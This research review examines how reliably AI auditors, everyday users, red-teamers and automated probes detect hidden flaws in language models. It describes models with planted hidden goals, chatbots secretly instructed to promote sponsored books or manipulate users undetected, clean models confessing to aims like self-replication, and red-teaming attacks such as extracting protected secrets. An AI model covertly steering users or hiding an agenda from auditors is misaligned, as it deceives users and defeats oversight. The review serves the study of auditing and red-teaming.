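In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI auditor had to distinguish models retrained by an attacker from models retrained harmlessly. When it could only question the models, it would rate the attacked model as more suspicious than a harmless one about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the harmless models, it caught only 7% of the attacked ones. An auditor that could read the training data caught 43% at the same false-alarm rate.

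Prasanna and colleagues tested an auditor that reads transcripts. They asked a model 50 questions, such as what makes it different from other AI assistants, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 one answer to each. Sonnet had to describe the model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none.

One of the models was Llama-70B, the ordinary model from which the flawed ones were made. Sonnet correctly concluded that it had no hidden quirk in 53% of draws when the model had only generic instructions, and in 49% when its instructions encouraged honesty. The figure fell to 8% when the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal. Under the same strict instructions, Sonnet was correct in 18% of draws about a second clean model, which had learned from the answers of another unmodified model. Depending on the model and its instructions, Sonnet reported a flaw that nobody had planted in 47% to 92% of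 draws.

At those rates, the mere fact that an auditor reports a flaw is very weak evidence that the model has one. If one model in ten is flawed and the auditor reports something about every flawed model, which is a generous assumption, a report raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 11% with a false-alarm rate of 92%, and to about 19% with a rate of 47%.

The rates are rough. All the draws for a given model and set of instructions came from the same 200 answers, and the rates cover only two clean models, so they may not hold for other clean models. Asking Sonnet to describe a *hidden* quirk may also have encouraged it to find one.

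But the models' own answers were partly to blame. Under the strict instructions, Llama-70B said its goal was to maximize user engagement. When asked what it would admit to in a simulation where honesty had no consequences, the other clean model said it prioritized replicating itself and accumulating data. Nobody had trained either model to have these goals. The answers were reasonable cause for alarm, but Sonnet mistakenly accepted them as true.

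A person who presses a chatbot to reveal its secret agenda could easily get the same kind of confession, and a screenshot of it would look damning. It would be safer to treat the confession as a hypothesis and check whether the model behaves that way.

The flaw an investigator describes can be useful information even when the fact that it reported a flaw is not. Under the strict instructions, when Sonnet read 20 answers from one of the flawed models, its description got at least the topic of the planted flaw right in 80% of draws. False reports were mostly about vague goals like engagement, which could describe almost any chatbot. A launch team could reasonably give such a report less weight than a report that the model favors Anthropic's researchers, which is specific and easy to test.

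Clean models' tendency to invent goals also casts some doubt on AuditBench's easiest successes. The invented goals overlap with two of the planted flaws, emotional bonding and self-promotion. Under the strict instructions, Llama-70B gave answers that counted as confessions to the first 9% of the time and to the second 6.5% of the time, although it had neither flaw. An investigator with ten guesses might therefore name one of them after talking to a clean model. Measuring how often that happens would require testing investigators on a set of clean models.

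### Did the models really have the planted flaws?

Failing to find a flaw counts against an auditor only if the model has that flaw. Before using 13 AuditBench models in their own experiment, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked whether each model showed its documented behavior. They set two requirements in advance. A model had to show the behavior in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the unmodified model, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points.

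Seven of the 13 passed. The six failures included flattery, self-promotion, agreeing with mistaken users and the preference for Russia's interests.

Failing a requirement doesn't prove that the flaw was absent. A model that agrees with 40% of users' mistakes would fail the first requirement, but any launch team would want to know about it. A flattering model could fail the second requirement because the unmodified model also flatters people.

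The 37% also came from different models. Kane and colleagues checked versions built on Qwen3-14B, which is much smaller than the Llama model used for the main results. Sheshadri and colleagues had scored all 56 of their Llama models on scenarios designed to bring out the flaws, and every one scored well above the original. But the Qwen versions had to meet a stricter standard, so we don't know how many of the Llama models would have passed it.

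The uncertainty could make a hit rate too high or too low. Suppose an auditor examines 13 supposedly flawed models and names the intended flaw for five, a hit rate of 38%. If only seven of the models really have their flaws, and all five successes are among those seven, the true hit rate is 71%. But if two of the five successes were guesses of "flattery" about models that flatter no more than the original, she found only three of the seven real flaws, or 43%, and the other two successes were false alarms that happened to match the intended flaw.

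The check is more helpful for particular flaws. The Qwen versions that favor Anthropic's researchers and that oppose AI regulation both passed, which shows that training can instill these flaws firmly while leaving the model's other behavior normal. The Llama version that favors Anthropic's researchers also showed its flaw plainly once the investigator had the right tool, so the flaw was present when the investigator missed it by chat alone. The Qwen version that favors Russia's interests failed the check, so the investigator may sometimes have been looking for a flaw that was barely present, which makes this preference harder to judge.

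## Experiments in which users talked to a biased model

The AI investigators in *AuditBench* knew that each model had a planted flaw, but someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a novel isn't looking for one. To measure how often such people notice a flaw anyway, researchers give a model a hidden aim, such as selling particular products, let people use it for an everyday task, and question them afterward. A launch team that tries out a new model by doing ordinary work with it is in much the same position as these users.

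Unlike most auditors, the users don't have to guess what triggers the bias, because the model's hidden instructions apply to every conversation. Users who don't report the bias therefore didn't notice it, didn't recognize it as bias, or chose not to mention it.

### Five ways to sell a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers each choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, but told only one group about this. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

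A typical session took about 11 minutes. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of every book the system had recommended to them and picked the ones it seemed biased toward.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of their picks that were sponsored | Detection accuracy |
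|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot: sponsored books first, but with ordinary descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Pushy chatbot: instructions to promote sponsored books strongly | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Subtle chatbot: instructions to promote them without arousing suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |
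| Labeled chatbot: as pushy, but with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |

Detection accuracy is the share of a participant's picks that were really sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who reported no bias. The pushy chatbot's users had a low average mostly because few of them noticed the bias, rather than because they blamed the wrong books. Only 22.3% reported bias, but on average 80.1% of the books those users picked were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the average accuracy across all of the chatbot's users, 17.9%.

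The bias was visible in the text. The pushy chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, and nearly always included superlatives or emotional language. It often added caveats to the other books. Even the subtle chatbot wrote 29 more words about sponsored books, although it was instructed to write descriptions of similar length.

Most users can fail to report a flaw even when it appears in every set of recommendations. They may mistake enthusiasm about a book for good service. Users of the pushy chatbot and the neutral one gave their overall experience the same average rating, 4.16 out of 5, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the bias.

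Shoppers also couldn't easily check a suspicion. No book came up twice in a session, so they couldn't repeat a request to see whether the same title got the same praise. An auditor could do this by starting a new session.

### How many people really noticed?

Some people report bias whatever the chatbot does. Among users of the neutral chatbot, 10.7% said they had noticed bias, which gives a rough idea of how many people do this. The chatbot wasn't entirely unbiased, since it showed sponsored books first. But only 37.6% of the books its users picked were sponsored, compared with about 20% if they had picked at random, so most of those who reported bias were probably reacting to something else.

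If 10.7% is the false-alarm rate, *d′* (zero means guessing) is about 0.5 for the pushy chatbot and 0.2 for the subtle one. The share of users who reported bias in the subtle chatbot, 14.6%, isn't significantly higher than 10.7%. Still, some of them must have noticed something, because 68% of their picks were sponsored.

The picks give another estimate of how many users really noticed the bias. If those users picked only sponsored books, and everyone else who reported bias picked at random, then about 17% of the pushy chatbot's users noticed it and about 9% of the subtle chatbot's did. These figures may be too high, because users who only vaguely suspected bias might have picked the book they had just chosen, and 61% of the pushy chatbot's users had chosen a sponsored one.

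But the question may also have missed people who did notice. Users of the labeled chatbot received a warning that it would promote some products, and then saw labels on those products. Even so, 60% of them reported no bias, and it is unlikely that they all overlooked the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to their judgment of the chatbot. People may also not call promotion "bias" when they have been told about it. If some users of the pushy chatbot recognized a sales pitch but didn't think of it as bias either, then 22.3% underestimates how many noticed.

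### When the question gives the answer away

An earlier experiment seems to show that people are much more observant. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in Britain spend ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The assistant had secret instructions to steer each person subtly toward one of them. Reversing the steering would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants.

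Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they felt the assistant had been trying to steer them toward a particular book. Only 38.8% failed to identify the steering, and 96.3% of those who said yes named the right book.

That means about 61% noticed, compared with 22% for the pushy chatbot, but the two experiments differed in several ways that affected how easy it was to notice. Werner and colleagues told participants beforehand that the assistant represented a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Participants had only two books to keep track of, and correct answers about the steering could earn them £2. The question also described the flaw, so someone who had noticed nothing during the chat could still work out an answer by remembering the seller's preferences and which book the assistant had talked about more. The assistant typically mentioned the favored book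 about 15 times and the other about nine.

Every participant in this experiment talked to an assistant that was steering them. Werner and colleagues did not include a neutral assistant because they expected its effect on choices to fall between those of the two versions that steered. That is reasonable for measuring persuasion, but it leaves the false-alarm rate unknown. If 11% of people would have accused a neutral assistant, *d′* would be about 1.5. If 45% would have, which is conceivable after that hint about the seller, *d′* would be about 0.4, slightly below the figure for the pushy chatbot.

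The answers about direction partly make up for this. With two books, a guesser would be right half the time, so a score of 96.3% means that at most about 7% of the yes answers were blind guesses. Most people who said yes could evidently tell which book the assistant favored when asked. The answers don't show how many would have mentioned the bias unasked, and a launch team that collects general impressions relies on people doing so.

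### What warnings do

A model's bias can still influence people who have been told about it or have noticed it. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a warning and labels raised the share of users who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%. The share who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that may be due to chance. In the experiment with the Murakami novels, the steering still had a significant effect on people who had noticed it.

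A more detailed warning had a much larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), by Smith, Eslami and colleagues. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. For example, the model might nudge someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Participants sent seven to ten messages. Before and after the conversation, they rated how true they thought a related statement was.

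The 250 people in the control group used an ordinary chat window. The other 238 used the same manipulative model through an interface called DISARM. After the model's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag under it showing the type of pressure, such as emotional or social. Users could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic and an explanation of which hidden incentive it might serve.

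People who used DISARM moved 78% less toward the belief the model promoted. They also rated the model's advice as more biased and the model as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned.

This doesn't show that DISARM made people better at working out a model's hidden aim. Before revealing the aim, the researchers asked everyone what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve, but they intended the answers only for exploratory analysis. A better score in the DISARM group would also be hard to interpret, because people could have taken the answer from the interface, which had already described the hidden incentives.

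DISARM displayed the tactic and incentive that the model had to write down before composing each reply, so the interface didn't detect the manipulation either. An outside auditor wouldn't have those plans. Smith and colleagues tried to do without them by having two of the researchers label 100 replies independently. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model given the same task hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

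This small side experiment may be more informative for auditors than the main result. The two researchers knew the model was manipulative and had a list of 17 tactics to look for, but they still often disagreed about how to classify a particular reply, which is another example of the evaluator effect.

Users can also sense a problem without being able to identify it. In interviews about an early version of DISARM, one participant felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me" but couldn't tell how. A report that vague from an auditor would give a launch team very little to test, although it might be a good reason to look further.

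None of these experiments asked warned participants to judge an honest model. Warnings might also make people accuse honest models more often, in which case some of the extra reports would be weaker evidence of detection than they seem. Smith and colleagues' participants rated manipulative advice as more biased after a warning, but perhaps they would also have rated good advice as more biased if it had a few tags under it.

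### Rating one chatbot at a time

It is hard to judge whether a chatbot is too agreeable without comparing it with another. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues recruited 266 people to consider a controversial topic, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. One group read a fixed statement. The other groups spent at least ten minutes debating a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which began by arguing against their view. For one of these groups, the researchers personalized the chatbot with each participant's age, occupation, opinions and other details.

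On a five-point scale of agreement, the standard chatbot moved an average of 1.19 points from its starting position, and the personalized one moved 1.48. Both moved mostly toward the participant's view. But participants' ratings of how sycophantic their chatbot had been, from 1 to 9, did not differ significantly, averaging 4.6 for the standard chatbot and 4.4 for the personalized one.

The personalized chatbot may not have been more sycophantic, so the experiment doesn't show that people missed extra sycophancy. With groups of just over 80 people, a difference of 0.29 points in how far the chatbots moved would arise by chance about one time in ten. The ratings also varied so much between people that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 points or more. Each participant talked to only one chatbot, so a rating of 4 from one person and 6 from another might reflect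 different ideas of what "overly agreeable" means.

Jiang and colleagues have better evidence that people underestimate how far a chatbot moves toward their opinion. The measured gap between the standard chatbot's opinion and the participant's shrank by about 44% of its scale, after adjusting for changes in the control group. Participants noticed the gap closing, but their ratings of it changed by only about 29% of their scale. The two scales are worded differently, so this comparison is rough.

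### Seeing both replies, and liking the worse one

Comparing replies seems to help people find flaws, though it helps more with some flaws than others. For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Shi, Xiao and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven manipulative patterns in chatbots' replies. For each pattern, participants read two replies to the same message, one manipulative and one neutral, without knowing which was which. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

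| Manipulative pattern | Participants who recognized it |
|---|---|
| Recommending products that the user didn't ask for | 31 of 34 |
| Sexual role-play, in this case with a 14-year-old | 31 of 34 |
| Posing as a licensed counselor | 29 of 34 |
| Padding an answer to prolong the conversation | 19 of 34 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 of 34 |
| Concealing where information came from | 15 of 34 |

The paper gives an overall recognition rate of 82.9%, but it also reports that participants recognized about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, which is 68%. The lower figure is more plausible because no pattern had a rate above 91% and three were at or below 56%, so the overall rate couldn't reach 82.9%.

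People recognized product promotion far more easily here than in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. Seeing a neutral reply next to the promotional one probably helped, as did the direct question. The promotion was also cruder. When the user asked what color of light is best for falling asleep, the chatbot added a list of lamps with prices.

Half the participants missed the flattery even with a neutral reply beside it, and some took the compliments for ordinary politeness. Whenever someone found neither reply manipulative, the interviewer helped by explaining the pattern, which gave participants increasing reason to expect manipulation in later pairs. The experiment measured how often participants recognized the manipulative reply, but not how often they would call a reply manipulative when both were harmless.

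Shi and colleagues also asked which reply people preferred. Most participants who recognized a manipulative pattern objected to it, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Other participants didn't notice the manipulation at all. One saw none in a reply that congratulates a user who has stopped taking medication and feels on a spiritual path, and found it "heart-warming". Somebody else might recognize the manipulation in that reply and still enjoy the encouragement.

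People who learn that a chatbot was biased don't always give up what they chose with its help. Salvi and colleagues let participants trade their book for a dollar, and about 150 of the pushy chatbot's 404 users kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, only 26 of those people switched to the dollar. Some of the others may have had an unsponsored book or liked their book anyway.

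Asking an auditor whether she prefers a reply is therefore a poor substitute for asking her whether it has a flaw. Many users likewise approved of a sycophantic ChatGPT update in 2025. Shi and colleagues asked the two questions separately, and a launch team could easily do the same.

### How far this applies to auditors

Trained auditors would probably notice more than these users did. They aren't distracted by having to choose a book, they know that a model might favor a sponsor, and they can ask for the same recommendation in several new sessions. But none of these experiments compared trained auditors with ordinary users, so we can't say how much more they would notice. An auditor who has an hour to check for a dozen possible flaws might not think to check for bias toward sponsored books.

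The results are more directly useful to a team that asks many people to try a model and counts their complaints. Suppose twenty testers each spend 11 minutes with the pushy chatbot. At the rates Salvi and colleagues found, four or five would report bias, compared with about two for the neutral chatbot. Chance could easily produce that difference. By the usual sample-size formula, the team would need about 160 testers per chatbot to reliably distinguish the pushy one from the neutral one, and about 1,100 per chatbot to distinguish the subtle one from the neutral one.

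The team could learn more from twenty testers by looking at which products they name. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random for each user, but a real sponsor would be the same for everyone. If four of the twenty testers complain and all four name books from the same publisher, the team has a specific suspicion to test, even though the other sixteen noticed nothing.

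## Experts, crowd workers and affected people as red-teamers

A red-teamer's job is to make a model misbehave, so red-teamers look for flaws that an ordinary user isn't thinking about. Some are security professionals, and others are doctors or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

Three kinds of expertise could make one red-teamer more useful than another. Some people know how to attack models and can get past safeguards that would stop a beginner. Some know a subject such as medicine and can tell when a confident answer is dangerous. Some belong to a group that the model may harm, so they may recognize an insult that other people miss. Skill at attacking mainly helps people provoke flaws, while medical training mainly helps them notice flaws, although a doctor also has a better idea of what to ask.

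To measure what each kind of expertise adds, researchers would have to give different people the same model and the same amount of time, and have the same judges score the results. Red-teaming exercises aren't usually set up this way because they are meant to find bad replies, not to compare testers.

### Crowd workers in 2022

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 American crowd workers to attack early Anthropic models, which were far weaker than today's. The workers held short conversations, mostly of one to four turns, and tried to make the model say something bad. They saw a few example topics but otherwise chose what to talk about, so their probing was nearly unstructured. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

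The crowd workers made 38,961 attacks, but about 50 workers made about 80% of them, an average of roughly 620 each. The rest averaged fewer than 30 each. The dataset therefore mainly reflects the habits and ideas of a small group. Some workers were also much more effective than others.

Some of those ideas were repetitive. A few workers wrote one sentence asking for an insulting word, then reused it, changing only the target and the word's first letter. The researchers paid for each set of five conversations, so reusing a prompt was a sensible way to earn money, but it revealed little new about the models.

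Ganguli and colleagues also saw no attacks that tried to get harmful code out of the models, even though the models had been trained on some code. When the researchers tested the models informally, they found a successful type of attack that wasn't in the dataset. This is some evidence that people who know models well find things that crowd workers miss. But the study didn't give a group of experts the same models and the same amount of time, so it doesn't show how much more experts would find.

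Some workers asked the model how to make weapons or drugs, and the researchers also didn't know whether these workers could tell a dangerous answer from nonsense.

Three reviewers then rated how far each of 1,000 sampled attacks had succeeded. On the five-point scale, agreement among the attacker and the reviewers had a kappa of 0.32 (1 would be perfect). It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. If a third of attacks succeed, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agree about 77% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. So when a crowd worker reported a success, another reader could easily have called it a failure.

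### Members of the groups concerned

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a fair comparison between kinds of people. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with one unnamed model. Their instructions named a rule to try to make the model break. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders carried out the rest. Most of the people who rated the conversations also belonged to that group, but the researchers deliberately collected some ratings from outsiders.

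| Measure | Members of the group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Ratings that found hate speech | 50% | about 40% |
| Ratings that found stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. Group members were therefore more likely to see hate speech in a conversation, but there is no good evidence that they were better at provoking it.

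The instructions may have hidden an advantage of group members, though, because they told every tester which group to target and which rule to break. In free conversation, members of a group might be more likely to raise the subject, and this experiment couldn't detect that. Testers also chose when to end each conversation, so they didn't all spend the same amount of time.

It's also unclear whether members were better at spotting hate speech or just counted more things as hate speech. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model let a user's offensive remark pass without comment. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have the best claim to judge it. That is reasonable, but it means the result depends partly on who defines the flaw. A launch team could learn from this result that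 changing the raters can shift the measured rate of hate speech by ten percentage points for the same model.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, worked with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on. Each spent 45 minutes drawing on their own experience to try to make a chatbot express that prejudice. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed.

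An outsider would probably not have thought of some of their ideas. One participant had worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in a certain area usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities. He had the chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university, then phones a friend to discuss the interview.

The success rate was 63%, or 80% if all the ambiguous attempts count as successes. This isn't directly comparable to the 26% in the *STAR* experiment, because the Korean participants judged their own attempts, mostly attacked a chatbot they already used, and had a sheet of suggested approaches. No outsiders took part, so we can't tell how much the participants' experience helped. Participants who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes (a correlation of 0.49), but they could have been either better at provoking prejudice or more inclined to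 see it.

The testers' distress also rose sharply during the session, and they came away thinking that other people viewed their group less favorably than they had believed before. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short. A company that wants affected people to test its models for longer would have to weigh the extra findings against the strain on the testers.

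### Doctors and medical answers

Medicine is a good place to look for the value of subject knowledge, because a wrong answer can sound perfectly sensible to a patient.

In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals worked in mixed teams to write 376 prompts based on realistic clinical work. Four versions of ChatGPT produced 1,504 replies to these prompts. Of those replies, 303 (20%) were inappropriate, and 71 of the inappropriate ones raised safety concerns.

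Many of the bad replies had subtle flaws. In one case, a model gave advice about a patient's pain and cited three articles. All three existed, and the model gave the right authors and journals, but none supported the advice. One was about health policy, another was a general essay on medicine, and the third compared treatments for depression. Someone had to know the literature or look up the articles to notice this.

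In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians judged chatbots' answers but didn't choose the questions. The researchers assembled 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines and put each to four chatbots in late 2024. Physicians rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. They rated 5.0% of Claude's answers unsafe and 13.5% of GPT-4o's, with the other two chatbots in between. The study was closer to structured evaluation than to red-teaming, the researchers' term for it, because the questions and rating form were fixed. Newer models have since replaced all four chatbots' models.

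When asked how to get mucus out of a child's throat, GPT-4o recommended plenty of fluids, including water and soup. It didn't mention that water can kill a young infant, and a parent would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

A doctor would probably notice more of these unsafe answers than an auditor with no medical training. But neither study had laypeople rate the same answers, so we can't say how many more. Chang and colleagues also didn't separate the clinicians' prompts from the engineers', so we can't tell whether medical training helped people write more revealing prompts.

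Both studies tested GPT-4o. The reviewers in the ChatGPT study flagged 14 of its 376 replies (3.7%) as safety problems, compared with the 13.5% that Draelos and colleagues report. The lower rate came from the exercise in which people were looking for problems. Differences in the questions and standards most likely explain the gap. Patients' questions were often short and left out age or medical history, so a chatbot could easily give advice that was dangerous for some patients. Also, only one physician rated each answer, and the evaluator effect suggests that another physician might have flagged different answers.

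*STAR* also used professionals, with medical staff rating the conversations about health and fact-checkers rating those about public affairs. It didn't compare them with lay raters either.

### One easy flaw found fifty times

Most red-teaming studies summarize their results as a success rate, the share of attempts that produce a bad reply. This rate is a very poor measure of coverage, the number of a model's flaws that the testers found.

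Suppose one red-teamer discovers that the careers assistant will write a cruel rejection letter if asked, and requests fifty of them, each for a different job. All fifty attempts succeed, but she has found only one flaw. A colleague makes fifty unrelated attempts, and six succeed, each exposing a different flaw. Her success rate is 100% and his is 12%, although he has found six times as many flaws.

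Red-teamers have good reasons to reuse attacks. Crowd workers paid per conversation can save time by doing so, and even people who aren't paid that way tend to repeat what works. One of the Korean participants made eight attempts, and five of them used the same approach with a different character.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported a success rate, but only 11 measured how varied the attacks were. Counting distinct flaws would be more informative, but it requires deciding when two bad replies show the same flaw, which usability researchers have found difficult.

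Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of red-teaming conversations with a sample of real conversations that users of a chatbot had flagged as unsatisfactory, sorting them all into twenty groups by topic. The red-teaming samples came from their own study, *STAR*, from Ganguli and colleagues' crowd workers and from the 2023 DEF CON event. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations, but about 1% of the *STAR* sample and about half a percent of each of the other two red-teaming samples. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the crowd workers' conversations but only 0.4% of the flagged ones.

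The samples came from different models, and some users had uploaded images, which red-teamers in *STAR* couldn't do. A complaint may also mean only that an answer was unhelpful. Still, gaps this large suggest that red-teamers concentrate on dramatic misbehavior. These red-teamers seldom asked for advice, which is when flattery and favoritism are more likely to appear.

### Who decides what counts as success?

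The number of successes also depends on who or what judges them, and increasingly the judge is software. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five worked out their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the scoring software.

To see how much this matters, the researchers attacked two small models from Meta, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and gave the same replies to eight automated evaluators taken from those papers. For one of the attacks, a researcher also judged all 1,040 replies by hand. By her count, the attack succeeded about equally often on Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. With one evaluator, the success rate was more than twice as high on Llama 2 as on Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), although this could be due to chance. With another, it was more than twice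 as high on Llama 3 (7.7% against 3.5%).

The evaluators all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but nearly all of these were clear failures. Of the 48 replies that the human judge counted as successes, 39 were among the 112 on which the evaluators disagreed. High overall agreement can therefore hide frequent disagreement about successes.

The evaluators disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it as violent, while two others treated it as a parody. Other disagreements came from mistakes, such as when one evaluator counted many refusals as successful attacks, mostly because the request had been about bombs or other weapons and the refusal mentioned them.

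A single evaluator can give very different success rates depending on the cutoff researchers choose. One of the eight evaluators scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The human judgments aren't definitive either, since they came from one person.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe three ways in which a comparison of success rates can go wrong.

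Success rates can differ because testers had unequal numbers of tries. In one published comparison, one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each request and needed only one to work, while the researchers judged the other on a single reply. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Human testers' scores can differ for the same reason. A tester who gets ten tries at each goal, each with a 5% chance of success, will reach 40% of her goals, while an equally skilled tester with one try at each will reach 5%.

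The requests can also be poorly chosen. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. A helpful answer counts as a successful attack, even though the model isn't misbehaving.

The third problem is that a judge may make different mistakes on different models. If a model gives a bad reply in a share α of attempts, the judge will report a rate of

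*H* × α + *F* × (1 − α),

where *H* is the judge's hit rate and *F* is its false-alarm rate. Suppose two models both misbehave half the time. On one of them, the judge catches 90% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 30% of the good ones, so it reports a rate of 60%. On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, and reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but it makes one look noticeably worse.

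The formula also shows why we can't compare experts with crowd workers by their self-reported successes. Suppose both groups get a bad reply in 20% of their attempts. The experts recognize 90% of the bad replies and wrongly flag 5% of the good ones, while the crowd workers recognize 50% and wrongly flag 15%. Both groups will report success in 22% of their attempts, but 82% of the experts' reports will be correct, compared with 45% of the crowd workers'.

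Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red-teaming itself. Even without a success rate, it can prove that a behavior is possible and turn up problems nobody had thought of.

### People against automated probing

Software can also carry out the attacks. The largest comparison of automated and manual attacks comes from security challenges, where success is much easier to define. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. In a typical challenge, the user succeeded by obtaining a secret the model was meant to protect. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

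Users chose whether to automate their attacks, so this wasn't an experiment. People who can write an attack program may be better at attacking models anyway. The challenges that users automated may also have differed in difficulty, since people have little reason to automate one that takes two minutes by hand. The researchers had to infer from the pattern of requests which sessions were automated. They also work for Dreadnode, which runs the platform.

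The most obvious difference is the number of attempts, which averaged about 470 in automated sessions and eight in manual ones. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed at least once 8% of the time, and 470 would do so 99% of the time. Automated sessions could therefore succeed far more often even if each attempt were no better than a manual one. That would still help an attacker, but it wouldn't show that the automated attempts were better designed.

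Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise a strategy and use software to try variations. This is plausible, but their totals are inconclusive. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for users who only automated. Many of the users who combined the two may have turned to automation because they had already failed by hand.

Park and colleagues' experiment with the shopping chatbot is better evidence for combining people and AI, because the same people worked with and without AI help. Their success rate was more than three times as high with help. The experiment doesn't show how the AI would have done on its own.

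Automated probes can now also adapt to a model's replies. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026), AI agents tested 15 models for problems such as bias and breaches of privacy. Each agent began with a set health-related question and adapted its next message to the model's reply, until the model broke a rule or the agent ran out of tries. Every model got the same opening questions, which is hard to arrange when people choose what to ask. But someone must define in advance what counts as breaking a rule.

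*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reports that human reviewers of medical answers found clinically important failures that automated scoring did not reliably catch, particularly when fluent writing hid a missing safety step or the wrong priorities.

### What people still contribute

Microsoft's red team has tested more than 100 AI products and relies heavily on software to write variations on a prompt, run attacks at scale and score replies. This automation also helps the team estimate how often a failure recurs. But Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) say in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team still needs people for several things.

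Red-teaming needs people with subject knowledge. The team found that language models could judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable in fields like medicine and cybersecurity. It brought in specialists when neither its own members nor a model could assess a reply. Red-teaming also needs people who know other languages and cultures, since a test written for American users may miss what would offend or harm people elsewhere. People also have to judge how a reply would feel to the person receiving it. To study this, the team played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one, and worked with experts in psychology and medicine on how to tell a risky reply from an acceptable one.

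These conclusions come from one company's experience, and the team didn't measure how much worse it would have done without people. Models have improved greatly since then, so they may now judge medical answers better.

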